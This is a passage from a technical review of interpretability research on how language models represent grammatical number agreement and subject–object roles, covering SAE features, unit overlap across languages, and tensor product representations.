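Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features scored 52.8 on average, and the 30 features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause scored 62.3. The corresponding scores for neurons were 32.6 and 30.2. But the raters often described what the texts were about and overlooked grammatical labels such as "plural nouns", so even an interpretable feature for number could get a topical label.

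In Pythia-70M, the strongest examples of the plural features suggest topics. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe feature 108 as a feature for animate nouns, especially people, and its strongest examples include *women*, *farmers* and *customers*. They also include *corporations*, *cities* and *departments*, so "plural people and organisations" is a better description. Feature 1173 is strongest on objects such as *balloons*, *lamps* and *trucks*, and feature 365 on words from art, religion and learning, such as *poets*, *saints* and *textbooks*.

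Feature 1173's effect on the verb is much more general than its strongest examples. From these lists alone, a reader would probably expect each feature to matter for its own group of nouns, but the published examples of test subjects are mostly people, and feature 1173 had a strength of 0.50 to 0.72 in those sentences, similar to or higher than feature 108's. Either it is also active on nouns for people, at levels too low to reach the list, or its direction overlaps with those of the other plural features.

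Feature 429 is active after plural subjects, but patching showed that the model uses it to choose a plural verb only when other words come between the subject and the verb. The label "plural subject" would fit the examples but leave out this condition. In "The dogs bark", the model relies on other features.

Pythia-70M also has features that mark plural nouns but don't affect the verb when researchers change them. Based on the examples that activate them most strongly, these features could be labeled "plural noun" just as reasonably as the features that do affect agreement. They may still have another use that a test based on verbs can't detect, such as helping the model choose between *it* and *they* later in a text.

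## Shared units across agreement types and languages

In English, verbs, determiners and pronouns must all match a noun in number. A determiner matches the noun it modifies, as in *these keys*, and a pronoun such as *themselves* matches the noun it refers to. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured how plural features affect the verb, which left open whether a model relies on the same components for determiners and pronouns.

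*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compares 67 English phenomena in seven models. It reports that three kinds of agreement share far more units than expected by chance, while many other phenomena share few. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports SAE features for number, gender and tense that recur across many languages. These results are good evidence of overlap, but they don't establish that a model has one general factor for agreement, because separate processes that depend on the same general-purpose units would also overlap.

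### Selecting units with minimal pairs

A unit is one coordinate of the token representation at one layer. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 3,072 coordinates each, so it has 86,016 units. The other models are GPT2-XL, Falcon3-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Mistral-7B. The sentences come from BLiMP, which has 1,000 minimal pairs for each of its 67 phenomena.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran each model on both sentences of every pair and recorded every unit's value at the last token, usually the closing punctuation mark. They dropped the sign and compared the remaining magnitudes with Welch's t-statistic:

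$$t = \frac{\bar{m}_1 - \bar{m}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\bar{m}_1$ and $\bar{m}_2$ are the unit's mean magnitudes on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are the variances, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of sentences. The set for that phenomenon is the 1% of units with the highest $t$, which is 860 units in Llama.

This procedure finds units that respond to a violation, not units that represent number. *The key is* and *the keys are* are both grammatical, so a unit that only separates singular from plural will have a $t$ near zero if the sentences are balanced. Dropping the sign also hides some units, such as one that averages +2 on grammatical sentences and −2 on ungrammatical ones, because the magnitude is the same on both. Missing these units could be a problem, given the evidence from Kong and colleagues that negative pre-activations matter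 for grammar.

### Stability and chance overlap

If $U_p$ and $U_q$ are the sets for two phenomena and each contains $k$ units, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(p, q) = \frac{|U_p \cap U_q|}{k}$$

Two random sets of 860 units in Llama would have 8.6 units in common on average, so chance overlap is 1%.

To check that the selection was stable, Kryvosheieva and colleagues split each phenomenon's pairs into two halves and selected units from each half separately. The overlap ranged from 63% to 95%, averaged over models. They also repeated the procedure using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, so units with unusually large or variable values don't explain the stability.

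BLiMP's sentences come from templates, which could also make two halves of the dataset look alike. However, units selected on BLiMP overlapped significantly with units selected on three other collections of minimal pairs, one of which had only 40 pairs.

### Switching the units off

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then used half of the pairs to select units, set those units to zero, and tested each model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points when the same number of random units were set to zero. The drop varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.9 points and Mistral 12.7, while the other five lost an average of 3.9, including DeepSeek, which lost only 0.8.

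The contrast between selected and random units also depends on how the ablation is done. Setting 5% of units to zero caused drops of 15.2 points for selected units and 12.7 for random ones. Setting them to the model's overall mean activation instead caused drops of 7.9 and 5.8. GPT2-XL may account for much of that change, because its mean is often far from zero, whereas the two replacements are nearly the same in most of the other models. Setting each unit to its own mean would be a gentler test.

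The selected units therefore matter for grammaticality judgements in at least some of the models. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each set only on the phenomenon used to select it. They didn't, for example, remove the subject–verb units and test determiners, so the evidence that phenomena share units is correlational, as they acknowledge.

### Which phenomena share units

Comparing every phenomenon with every other gives 2,211 pairs. The table shows average overlaps over the seven models.

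| Sets compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two determiner–noun phenomena | 68.9% |
| Two subject–verb phenomena | 40.3% |
| Two pronoun-agreement phenomena | 23.1% |
| Phenomena from different agreement categories | 15.3% to 23.2% |
| An agreement phenomenon and word substitution | 13.3% |
| An agreement phenomenon and a non-agreement phenomenon | 5.7% to 8.2% |
| Random sets | 1% |

The figure for determiners partly reflects how similar the materials are. The most similar pair, at 86%, tests the same rule twice, changing the noun in one version and the determiner in the other. The figure for pronouns comes from a single comparison, between gender and number agreement.

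The overlap between different agreement categories is more informative. It is two to four times their overlap with non-agreement phenomena, even though *these keys* and *the girls hurt themselves* involve different words and structures. Outside agreement, BLiMP's categories mostly don't match the units. For example, each quantifier phenomenon has a stable set of units, but these sets overlap little. No unit in any model belongs to all 67 sets, and the most widely shared one, in Gemma, belongs to 52.

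To control for sensitivity to meaning, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in a grammatical sentence with another of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that the result was still grammatical. They read the 13.3% overlap between agreement units and units that respond to the swapped word as evidence that agreement units mainly capture syntax, since the overlap between agreement categories is higher. But 13.3% is only slightly below the lowest overlap between agreement categories, and well above the average overlap between agreement units and units that respond to other syntactic violations.

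### Agreement units in other languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the analysis in Gemma with 45 Russian and 38 Chinese phenomena. Agreement categories were again among the most coherent, though not all stood out. Russian and English agreement phenomena shared 10.0% of their units on average, and Chinese and English ones shared 2.2%. The Chinese figure is likely low because Chinese agreement is a different phenomenon. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so the benchmark tests pronouns and classifiers, small words whose choice depends on the noun's meaning. Unstable selection can't explain the low figure, because selection was more consistent between the two halves of the Chinese data (82%) than between the Russian halves (66%).

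A broader comparison covered units selected for subject–verb number agreement in 90 languages. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions in a typological database, those with more similar syntax shared more units. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) had earlier also found agreement neurons shared across languages in causal language models.

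There are two statistical reasons to be careful with the trend. The 1,586 pairs of languages are not independent observations, because each language appears in dozens of them. And if a language's units are unstable, they can't overlap much with any other language's. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, had both problems with agreement probes for 17 languages. The probes transferred less well between more distant languages, but four of them, including those for Hindi and Turkish, were at or below chance even in their own language, and most of these were among the most distant languages in the sample. Rahbar also tested adding one language's agreement direction to the model while it processed text in another language. The benefit seemed to decline with distance when each pair was treated as an independent observation (p = 0.0006), but not when each language was (p = 0.155). The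 decline in probe transfer held up even when languages were treated as the observations, so the unit trend might too. Checking would require stability scores for all 57 languages.

Similar languages also tend to share vocabulary and an alphabet. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for units that respond mainly to one language. For Hindi, they found nearly separate sets of units for text in its own script and text in Latin letters. These units identify languages, not agreement, but the same comparison would be useful for agreement units, and Serbian would suit it well because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic. If the agreement units changed with the alphabet, part of the typological trend would be due to shared alphabets.

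### Features for number, gender and tense in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for shared directions instead of shared coordinates. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, which is a mostly English model, and Aya-23-8B, which is built for 23 languages. They then used sentences from Universal Dependencies treebanks to train a separate linear probe for each combination of language and grammatical property, such as past tense in Polish.

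They used integrated gradients, as Marks and colleagues did for English agreement, to estimate how much each feature changed a probe's output. They kept the 32 most influential features for each language and property, then compared the sets across languages. Up to 50% of the features were shared, and one feature was influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

This percentage is an intersection over union, which is stricter than the unit study's measure. Two sets of 32 with a score of 50% have about 21 features in common, or 67% of each set. Random choice from some 33,000 features is too easy a baseline, because it would almost never produce a match, while some real features are active on nearly everything. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared the features that the same content activates in different languages, scripts and wordings, and found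 an overlap of 0.39, against 0.13 for a random baseline. A better baseline from Brinkmann and colleagues' data is the overlap between the shared features of different properties, which averaged 13.9%. Masculine and singular overlapped by 40.6%, probably because many languages express both in one word, such as French *il*.

Brinkmann and colleagues ran two kinds of intervention. In the probe test, removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered average probe accuracy in Llama to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small group accounts for most of the drop. But they noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output text.

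The translation test examines the model's behaviour more directly. One feature per property was picked by hand and set to a multiple of its highest normal activation while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. A probe then judged whether the translation had changed, for example from present to past tense. Each setting had 64 examples. A single feature was often enough to change the intended property, and the other properties rarely changed with it. For some properties it was not enough, and in freer text the intervention sometimes produced nonsense. The activations were also far outside the normal range, so the test doesn't show how the model normally uses these features.

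### One agreement factor or common general-purpose units

The overlap between agreement types has two plausible explanations. The model might have one abstract agreement factor that tracks whether any two linked words match. Or it might handle determiners, verbs and pronouns separately, each using units that also serve many other purposes, such as registering that the last few words were unlikely.

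The word-substitution result favours general-purpose units, because a random noun makes a sentence less likely without breaking any rule of agreement. The location of the units may also support this view. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of attention and feedforward steps separately, they found the units for subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement concentrated in the final layers, where the model is close to its prediction, rather than in the middle layers, where syntactic probes usually work best.

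*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the general-purpose reading. Hardy and Padó looked in six models for SAE features that were more active on BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences than on its grammatical ones, and set them to zero. Removing a real violation detector should make ungrammatical sentences more likely and leave grammatical ones almost unchanged. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removing 15 features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23. Only one of 13 phenomena passed all of their criteria with statistical significance in GPT-2, and none did in the other five models. The SAEs may have missed an agreement factor or split it across several features, so these results don't rule one out. They do show that components selected by comparing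 grammatical and ungrammatical sentences often affect sentences in general.

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) provides evidence for a common agreement process by tracing both subject–verb agreement and reflexive pronouns to the attention step of layer 6 in GPT-2 Small. Removing the neurons found for either phenomenon lowered accuracy on it, while removing random neurons did not. However, two processes can occur in the same attention step without using the same neurons, and the method found no circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Medium.

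### Why units and features can disagree

A feature is a direction, which usually involves many units. Suppose a model had only two units, and represented verb agreement along (0.8, 0.6) and determiner agreement along (0.6, −0.8). These directions are at right angles, so a researcher could remove either factor without affecting the other. But both directions have large values on both units, so a unit-based comparison would find complete overlap, and switching off either unit would damage both kinds of agreement.

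Unit overlap can also understate how much two kinds of agreement share. If one factor served both and was spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, each coordinate would carry only about 0.018 of the factor's strength. Noise would then largely determine which units reached the top 1%, and the two kinds of agreement might appear to share little even though they used the same factor.

Counting matching SAE features can also mislead, because an SAE might learn separate features for English and Russian plurals even though their directions are nearly parallel. The count would miss this similarity, but the cosine between the directions would reveal it. Verma and colleagues got different results from neurons and SAE features on the same data. In Llama-3.2-1B, shuffling the words of each sentence left the selected neurons fairly stable in all the languages but changed more of the selected features in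 several languages with Latin script.

The same issue may explain why studies disagree about how widely syntax is shared. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that syntactic phenomena were mostly separate, with agreement as the striking exception. By contrast, *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) searched for directions in Pythia-6.9B and found a representation common to seven constructions, including questions and topicalisation (as in "This book, I liked"). *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that the effects in that study were stronger when the two sentences matched in animacy, so even a shared direction may depend partly on the particular words.

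### Experiments that would separate the two readings

The simplest experiment still to be done is to remove units selected on one construction and test the model on the other constructions. It needs controls, because damage to several kinds of agreement would be consistent with either interpretation.

| Intervention | If there is one agreement factor | If processes use common general-purpose units |
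|---|---|---|
| Remove the units shared by all agreement types | All agreement suffers, but little else does | Agreement suffers, and so do unrelated predictions |
| Remove the units found only for subject–verb agreement | Little changes | Verbs suffer more than pronouns or determiners |
| Change number along a direction learned from verbs | Pronouns change number too | Pronouns need not change |

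Lepori and colleagues carried out this kind of removal on a small model trained on two arithmetic tasks. Both tasks used one shared intermediate value, and each also used one of its own. Removing the circuit for the shared value reduced accuracy to about 4% on both tasks. Removing the circuit for the first task's own value reduced accuracy to 3% on the first task and 28% on the second. Removing the circuit for the second task's own value reduced it to 5% on the second task and 48% on the first. So even with a known structure, removal considerably damaged the other task. When they erased the same values with amnesic probing, accuracy collapsed on both tasks every time, so that method would have revealed none of the structure.

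Changing number is therefore a more precise test than removing units. Damage to a general-purpose unit can make a model worse at agreement, but it shouldn't reliably turn *himself* into *themselves*. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used such a method across languages. They learned a single direction $a$ of length one and replaced only the part of the representation that lies along it:

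$$b' = b + \big((s - b) \cdot a\big)\, a$$

Here $b$ is the representation in one sentence, such as "The man near the cabinet", and $s$ is the representation at the same place in "The men near the cabinet". Training adjusts $a$ until the change makes the model prefer *are* to *is*. Boguraev and colleagues then applied the direction from each language in the study, including English, to other languages.

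They tested subject–verb number, pronoun gender and filler-gap questions in four models and 15 languages, though not every language has all three constructions. Directions transferred significantly better to the same construction in other languages than to a different construction. This counts against the idea that the directions are general-purpose, since they would then have worked about as well across constructions. Transfer was also weaker between languages with less similar syntax, in an analysis that allowed for differences between individual languages. This causal evidence supports the typological trend in the unit study.

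The comparison between constructions paired number with gender, so it couldn't show whether verbs and pronouns share a factor for number. A direct test would be to learn the direction for number from "The man near the cabinet *is*" and "The men near the cabinet *are*", then apply it where the next word is *himself* or *themselves*. If the pronoun changed number as reliably as the verb, and gender and unrelated words stayed the same, the two kinds of agreement would share a factor for number. A factor for agreement in general would also have to work for gender.

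## Subject and object roles separated from the words that fill them

A model that reads "The dog chases the cat" has to record which animal is chasing the other. It could have a separate factor for every combination, such as "*dog* as subject", or represent *dog* once and combine it with a role that works for any noun. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, looked for such reusable roles in six transformers. A sum of word–role pairs reproduced most of the variation in the models' sentence vectors. In the three embedding models, it also predicted the vectors of sentences with word–role pairs that were absent from the data used to fit it. But in every sentence the subject was both the first noun and the person who acts, so the role may represent one of those properties instead of the grammatical subject.

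### Multiplying a word by a role

Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations in 1987 as a way for a neural network to represent structures made of symbols. Each word has a vector $v_i$, and each role has a vector $r_i$. Multiplying every number in one by every number in the other gives a matrix for the pair, and the matrices for all the pairs add up to the representation of the sentence:

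$$T = \sum_i v_i\, r_i^{\top}$$

Suppose that *dog* is (1, 2), *cat* is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, "dog chases cat" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

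and "cat chases dog" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 3 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the word vectors without roles, as a bag of words does, gives (4, 3) for both sentences. The matrices differ, so they preserve who chases whom.

Unbinding finds which word is the subject by multiplying the matrix by a vector that has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here that vector is (0.5, 0.5), half the subject role. The first matrix gives (1, 2), the vector for *dog*, and the second gives (3, 1), the vector for *cat*. Unbinding is exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

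A model with reusable roles has much less to learn. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, it would need a million vectors to store each combination separately, but only 50,020 if it can combine word vectors with role vectors. The shared factor for "subject" would then be the whole subspace that contains every word's contribution as a subject, rather than a single direction, because *dog* and *cat* add different matrices when they are subjects.

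### Fitting the vectors of six models

Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the X will V the Y", such as "the tutor will help the engineer". They chose the two nouns from 77 occupations and the verb from *see*, *help*, *visit*, *teach* and *call*, which gives 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 sentences. Three of the models are causal language models, for which they used the final-layer vector of the period to represent the sentence. The other three are embedding models, which are trained to produce one vector for a whole text.

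For each model, Zhang and McCoy trained an encoder that never sees the model's own vector as input. It receives three pairs, such as *tutor* with subject, *help* with verb and *engineer* with object, and calculates

$$\hat{h} = M\,\text{vec}(T) + b$$

where $\text{vec}(T)$ is the matrix written out as one long list. Training adjusts the word vectors, the role vectors, $M$ and $b$ to bring $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to the model's vector $h$. The matrix $M$ is necessary because a model could arrange the same information along any axes.

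The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variance that the encoder explains on held-out sentences.

| Model | Type | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language | 0.64 |

The encoder leaves 26% to 36% of the variance in the language models unexplained. Zhang and McCoy suggest this is because nobody trained the period's vector to represent a sentence. The frame never changes, so the three chosen words determine the vector, apart from small rounding errors. The encoder adds one contribution per word, so it can't represent anything that depends on a combination of words. Unless training went badly, most of the unexplained variance must therefore come from such combinations. For example, the period's vector helps predict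 the next sentence, which may depend on who is teaching whom.

The part of the vector that the encoder's approximation leaves out does not seem to be needed for identifying the words. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of encoder to similar sentences in seven language models, including OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct each sentence from the model's actual vector for the period. When they gave this network the encoder's approximation instead, it still reconstructed every sentence correctly.

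### Pairs that the encoder has never seen

A good fit does not show that the roles are reusable. Zhang and McCoy gave each of the 82 words a vector of at least 128 numbers, so the word vectors can all be linearly independent, and $M$ can then assign an unrelated vector to each of the 159 possible pairs. The encoder would fit equally well if the model stored "*chef* as subject" and "*chef* as object" as two unrelated items.

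Withholding some of the pairs during training helps distinguish the two possibilities. Zhang and McCoy removed every sentence with one of seven nouns as subject, including *professor* and *coach*, or one of seven other nouns as object, including *engineer* and *barber*. The encoder could still learn *professor* from sentences in which it is the object. If the model uses reusable roles, those sentences should be enough to predict the noun's contribution as a subject.

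The predictions were nearly as good for unseen pairs as for familiar ones. $R^2$ fell from 0.97 to 0.96 for ModernBERT, from 0.99 to 0.96 for EmbeddingGemma and from 0.96 to 0.94 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A sentence with one unseen pair still contains two familiar ones, so even an encoder with no information about the unseen pair would explain some of the variance. The test lacks a comparison with an encoder that uses the average subject in place of the withheld noun. Still, scores this high would be surprising if the two forms of each noun were unrelated.

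Zhang and McCoy ran this test only on the embedding models, but McCoy and colleagues ran a similar one on language models. They used sentences with four nouns, such as "the spy helped the poet, and the chef called the judge", and again fed the approximations to the network that reconstructs sentences. If the encoder represented which words were present but not where the unseen pairs belonged, the network would order $n$ unseen pairs correctly only by chance, once in $n!$ attempts, or one time in six for three pairs. The middle layers of all seven language models scored well above this baseline. McCoy and colleagues also checked the method on artificial models whose structure they knew, and it generalised to new pairs only when the model combined words with roles.

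The encoder was not trained on these pairs, but the language models almost certainly were. The experiments therefore show that the models represent familiar combinations systematically, but not that they can handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues point out that neural networks often fail at new combinations. In an experiment they cite, networks trained on sentences with *hedgehog* only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. They raise the possibility that training gives related vectors to related combinations only if those combinations occur in the training data.

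### Probes and edits calculated from the roles

If the encoder describes a model's vectors correctly, we should be able to calculate the results of other methods from it. To build a probe for the subject, Zhang and McCoy approximately reverse $M$ to turn the model's vector back into the matrix $T$, unbind the subject role, and compare the result with the vectors of all 77 nouns. All three steps are linear, so they combine into one linear probe, which needs no training of its own. The object probe uses the same word vectors and changes only the role.

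| Model | Property | Trained probe | Calculated probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| | Object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| | Object | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Subject | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| | Object | 99.9% | 98.3% |

Guessing would be right 1.3% of the time, so even the lowest score is far above chance. Zhang and McCoy take the results to suggest that probes for different roles draw on the same word vectors. However, the calculation would also work if the model stored each pair separately, because the encoder's word vectors could then serve only as identification numbers. The withheld pairs are better evidence for shared word vectors.

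The same limitation applies to additive analogies. If the subject's contribution is simply added to the rest, replacing *doctor* with *lawyer* in "the doctor will see the chef" should shift the vector in the same way whatever the other words are. In ModernBERT, such shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 across sentences, and the shifts calculated from the encoder matched the real ones with a cosine of 0.94. This supports the idea that the contributions add up, but a separate vector for "*lawyer* as subject" would produce the same shift, because the role never changes.

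For the interventions, Zhang and McCoy gave the language models prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the right continuation is *linguist*. A second prompt has *actor* in place of *linguist*. Ordinary activation patching here copies one token's whole vector from one run into the other and scores the change in the answer. For comparison, Zhang and McCoy fitted an encoder to each layer and used it to calculate the second vector from the first:

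$$h_{\text{actor}} \approx h_{\text{linguist}} + M\,\text{vec}\big((v_{\text{actor}} - v_{\text{linguist}})\, r_{\text{subject}}^{\top}\big)$$

The calculated patches had almost exactly the same effects as the real ones. Across all layers and token positions, their scores correlated above 0.999 in each of the three models, with an average difference of about 0.001. At any layer, only a few positions affect the answer much, so many of the matching scores are probably close to zero.

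The edits show that the models' answers depend on the information the encoder captures, but they don't show that the answers depend on the role. In the early layers, the edits work at the subject noun itself, where they may succeed only because they exchange one noun for another. A useful control would bind the same two nouns to the object role. If that edit worked equally well at the subject noun, the effect there would not depend on $r_{\text{subject}}$.

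### Sparse autoencoder features scored without reading examples

Most evaluations of SAE features rely on a label that a person or language model wrote after reading examples. Here, Zhang and McCoy know in advance which of 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs each sentence contains. They score the features directly against these 159 combinations of position and word, such as "*actor* as subject", which serve as the true concepts.

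Their feature quality score is the same AUROC used in label scoring, but with the true concept in place of a written label. Ties count as half, so a feature that is equally active on every sentence scores 50%.

The score can reveal errors that would not be visible in a list of top-activating examples. Suppose a feature is active only when *actor* is the subject and the verb is *see*. All its strongest examples have *actor* as the subject, so a reader might label it "*actor* as subject". But the feature is inactive on the four-fifths of *actor*-subject sentences that have another verb, and those sentences tie with sentences that lack the concept. Its quality is therefore 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%.

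Zhang and McCoy compared three kinds of SAE. The first is an ordinary TopK SAE, which learns without labels. The second has 159 features and an extra loss that trains each feature to track its own concept. The third is calculated from the encoder, much as the probes are, and has one feature for each word–role pair.

| Model | TopK SAE | SAE trained with the concepts | SAE calculated from the roles |
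|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The calculated features are nearly as good as the trained ones, and sometimes better. An SAE feature for "*actor* as subject" can therefore have parts, including one it shares with the feature for "*actor* as object". An ordinary SAE doesn't show this structure because it lists the two as separate features.

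The scores for the TopK SAEs are harder to interpret. Their features have no assigned concept, so Zhang and McCoy gave each one whichever of the 159 concepts it matched best on the training sentences, which raises the score even for a meaningless feature. If the three words contribute equally to the variance and the contributions of different nouns follow a bell curve, a random direction would score between 85% and 90% after the same selection, by a rough estimate that ignores the zeros sparsity introduces. Scoring random directions the same way would show how much of EmbeddingGemma's 92.6%, for example, reflects what the SAE learned.

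The apparent advantage of the language models over the embedding models is also uncertain, because Zhang and McCoy selected their SAEs differently. For the language models, they chose the TopK SAEs with the highest feature quality on validation sentences. For the embedding models, they chose by sparsity and reconstruction. The score also averages over features rather than concepts, so it would not fall if no feature tracked "*barber* as object". The language models' TopK SAEs keep 64 or 128 features active on sentences that contain only three concepts, so several features must track the same concept or something else.

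In this experiment, a high $R^2$ is only weak evidence that the word–role pairs are the right units. The calculated SAEs explain 98% to 99% of the variance in the language models, although the encoder they come from explains only 64% to 74%. An SAE takes the model's real vector as input and can give each feature any positive activation, whereas the encoder can only treat a word as present or absent. Graded activations on 159 features can therefore capture much of what the encoder misses.

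### Learning which role each word has

Zhang and McCoy decided beforehand that the roles were subject, verb and object. The earliest study in this line of work also fixed the roles beforehand, but it compared several sets. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of digits. They then replaced each network's vector with an encoder's approximation based on one set of roles, and counted how often the network still gave the right output. For a network that reads from left to right, the output was right 87% of the time with positions counted from the left, 11% with positions counted from the right, and over 99% with both counts together. For a network that processes its input as a tree, the roles had to be tree positions.

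The results for real sentences were very different. In four sentence encoders of the time, giving every word the same role worked nearly as well as any other scheme on most tests. Those encoders seem to have stored mainly a bag of words, with incomplete information about structure. The method can therefore show that role structure is mostly absent, which makes the later positive results more meaningful.

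In that study, the encoder learned the vector for each role, but the researchers still decided which word had which role. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) automated this decision. A small recurrent network reads the sentence and assigns each word a weighted mixture of up to 50 unnamed roles, and an extra training term pushes each mixture towards a single role.

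They tested it on a recurrent network trained on SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands such as "jump opposite left" into action sequences (turn left, turn left, jump). With learned roles, the approximated vectors produced the correct actions 94.8% of the time. The best hand-defined scheme, which identifies a word's role by its two neighbours, reached 44.0%, and the others stayed below 11%. Forcing every word to have exactly one role and retraining the encoder gave 92.4%, so the learned roles are nearly distinct categories.

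Soulos and colleagues studied the assignments and wrote rules that predict which role a word will get. The rules worked equally well on new commands. They also used the roles to edit the network's vectors, and the network's actions changed as predicted. Learned roles need interpreting, as SAE features do, but here a written rule can be tested on every word instead of a few strong examples. However, SCAN has a tiny vocabulary and a completely regular grammar, and the network is not a transformer. Learning the roles in a modern language model from ordinary English would be much harder.

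### Subject, first noun or person who acts

In "the chef will help the pilot", *chef* is the subject, the first noun, and the person who helps. These three properties always occur together in Zhang and McCoy's sentences, so the role vector they call "subject" could represent any of them, and the tests above would give the same result whichever it was. Nastase and Merlo's phrase patterns had the same weakness, because a fixed template makes position a reliable clue to structure.

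Two other kinds of sentence would separate the three properties:

| Sentence | First noun | Subject of *help* | Person who helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chef will help the pilot | chef | chef | chef |
| The chef will be helped by the pilot | chef | chef | pilot |
| It is the pilot that the chef will help | pilot | chef | chef |

A researcher could fit the roles on active sentences, then unbind the "subject" role from the vectors of the other two constructions. If the role is grammatical, the answer should be *chef* both times. If it tracks position, the second answer should be *pilot*. If it tracks who acts, the first answer should be *pilot*. The extra words in the new constructions will shift the whole vector, so the researcher would have to refit the offset $b$ while keeping the words and roles fixed.

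McCoy and colleagues provide some evidence from more varied sentences, including passives, relative clauses and sentences with two clauses. They compared roles based on a word's distance from both ends of the sentence with roles based on its path through the dependency tree. The distance-based roles worked much better for the periods' vectors, even when the network that reads the vectors had to produce a parse instead of the sentence itself. They conclude that these vectors mainly record word order. Since Zhang and McCoy also used the period's vector for their language models, "first noun" may be a more accurate name than "subject" for the role they found there.

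The vectors of the words themselves seem to contain more structure. McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B make sentences passive, change their tense or turn them into questions, while replacing its vectors for the input words at every layer with approximations. Approximations based on roles such as "adjective modifying the direct object" worked better than those based on linear positions, and the model performed almost as well with them as with its own vectors.

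They also changed a word's role while keeping the word. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted *polite* in its object role and added it in its subject role, at every token the change should affect. The model then behaved as if its input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense task, such edits succeeded 98% of the time for adjectives, 89% for prepositional phrases and 96% for relative clauses. Edits based on word order instead of sentence structure mostly failed.

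This is much stronger evidence for a grammatical role than exchanging one subject for another, because the word stays the same and only its place in the structure changes. It rules out linear position as the full explanation in GPT-OSS-20B, at least for these tasks. But every input sentence had an active main clause, so its subject was also the one who acted. Repeating the role edits on passive inputs would show whether the model's role belongs to the subject or to the person who acts.

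## Factor analysis of local regions in Llama and Gemma

In all the earlier cases, a factor is meant to be the same wherever it occurs, so Zhang and McCoy's subject role has to be the same for *chef* and *pilot*. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the token representations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into thousands of regions and gives each region its own small set of factors. Some regions contain one word in many contexts, while others cover a topic such as films. Variation inside the one-word regions was more often "syntactic", but the paper's label covers anything to do with surface form, including capital letters and punctuation. The results are therefore better evidence for local structure in general than for shared syntactic factors.

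### Factor analysis and the rotation problem

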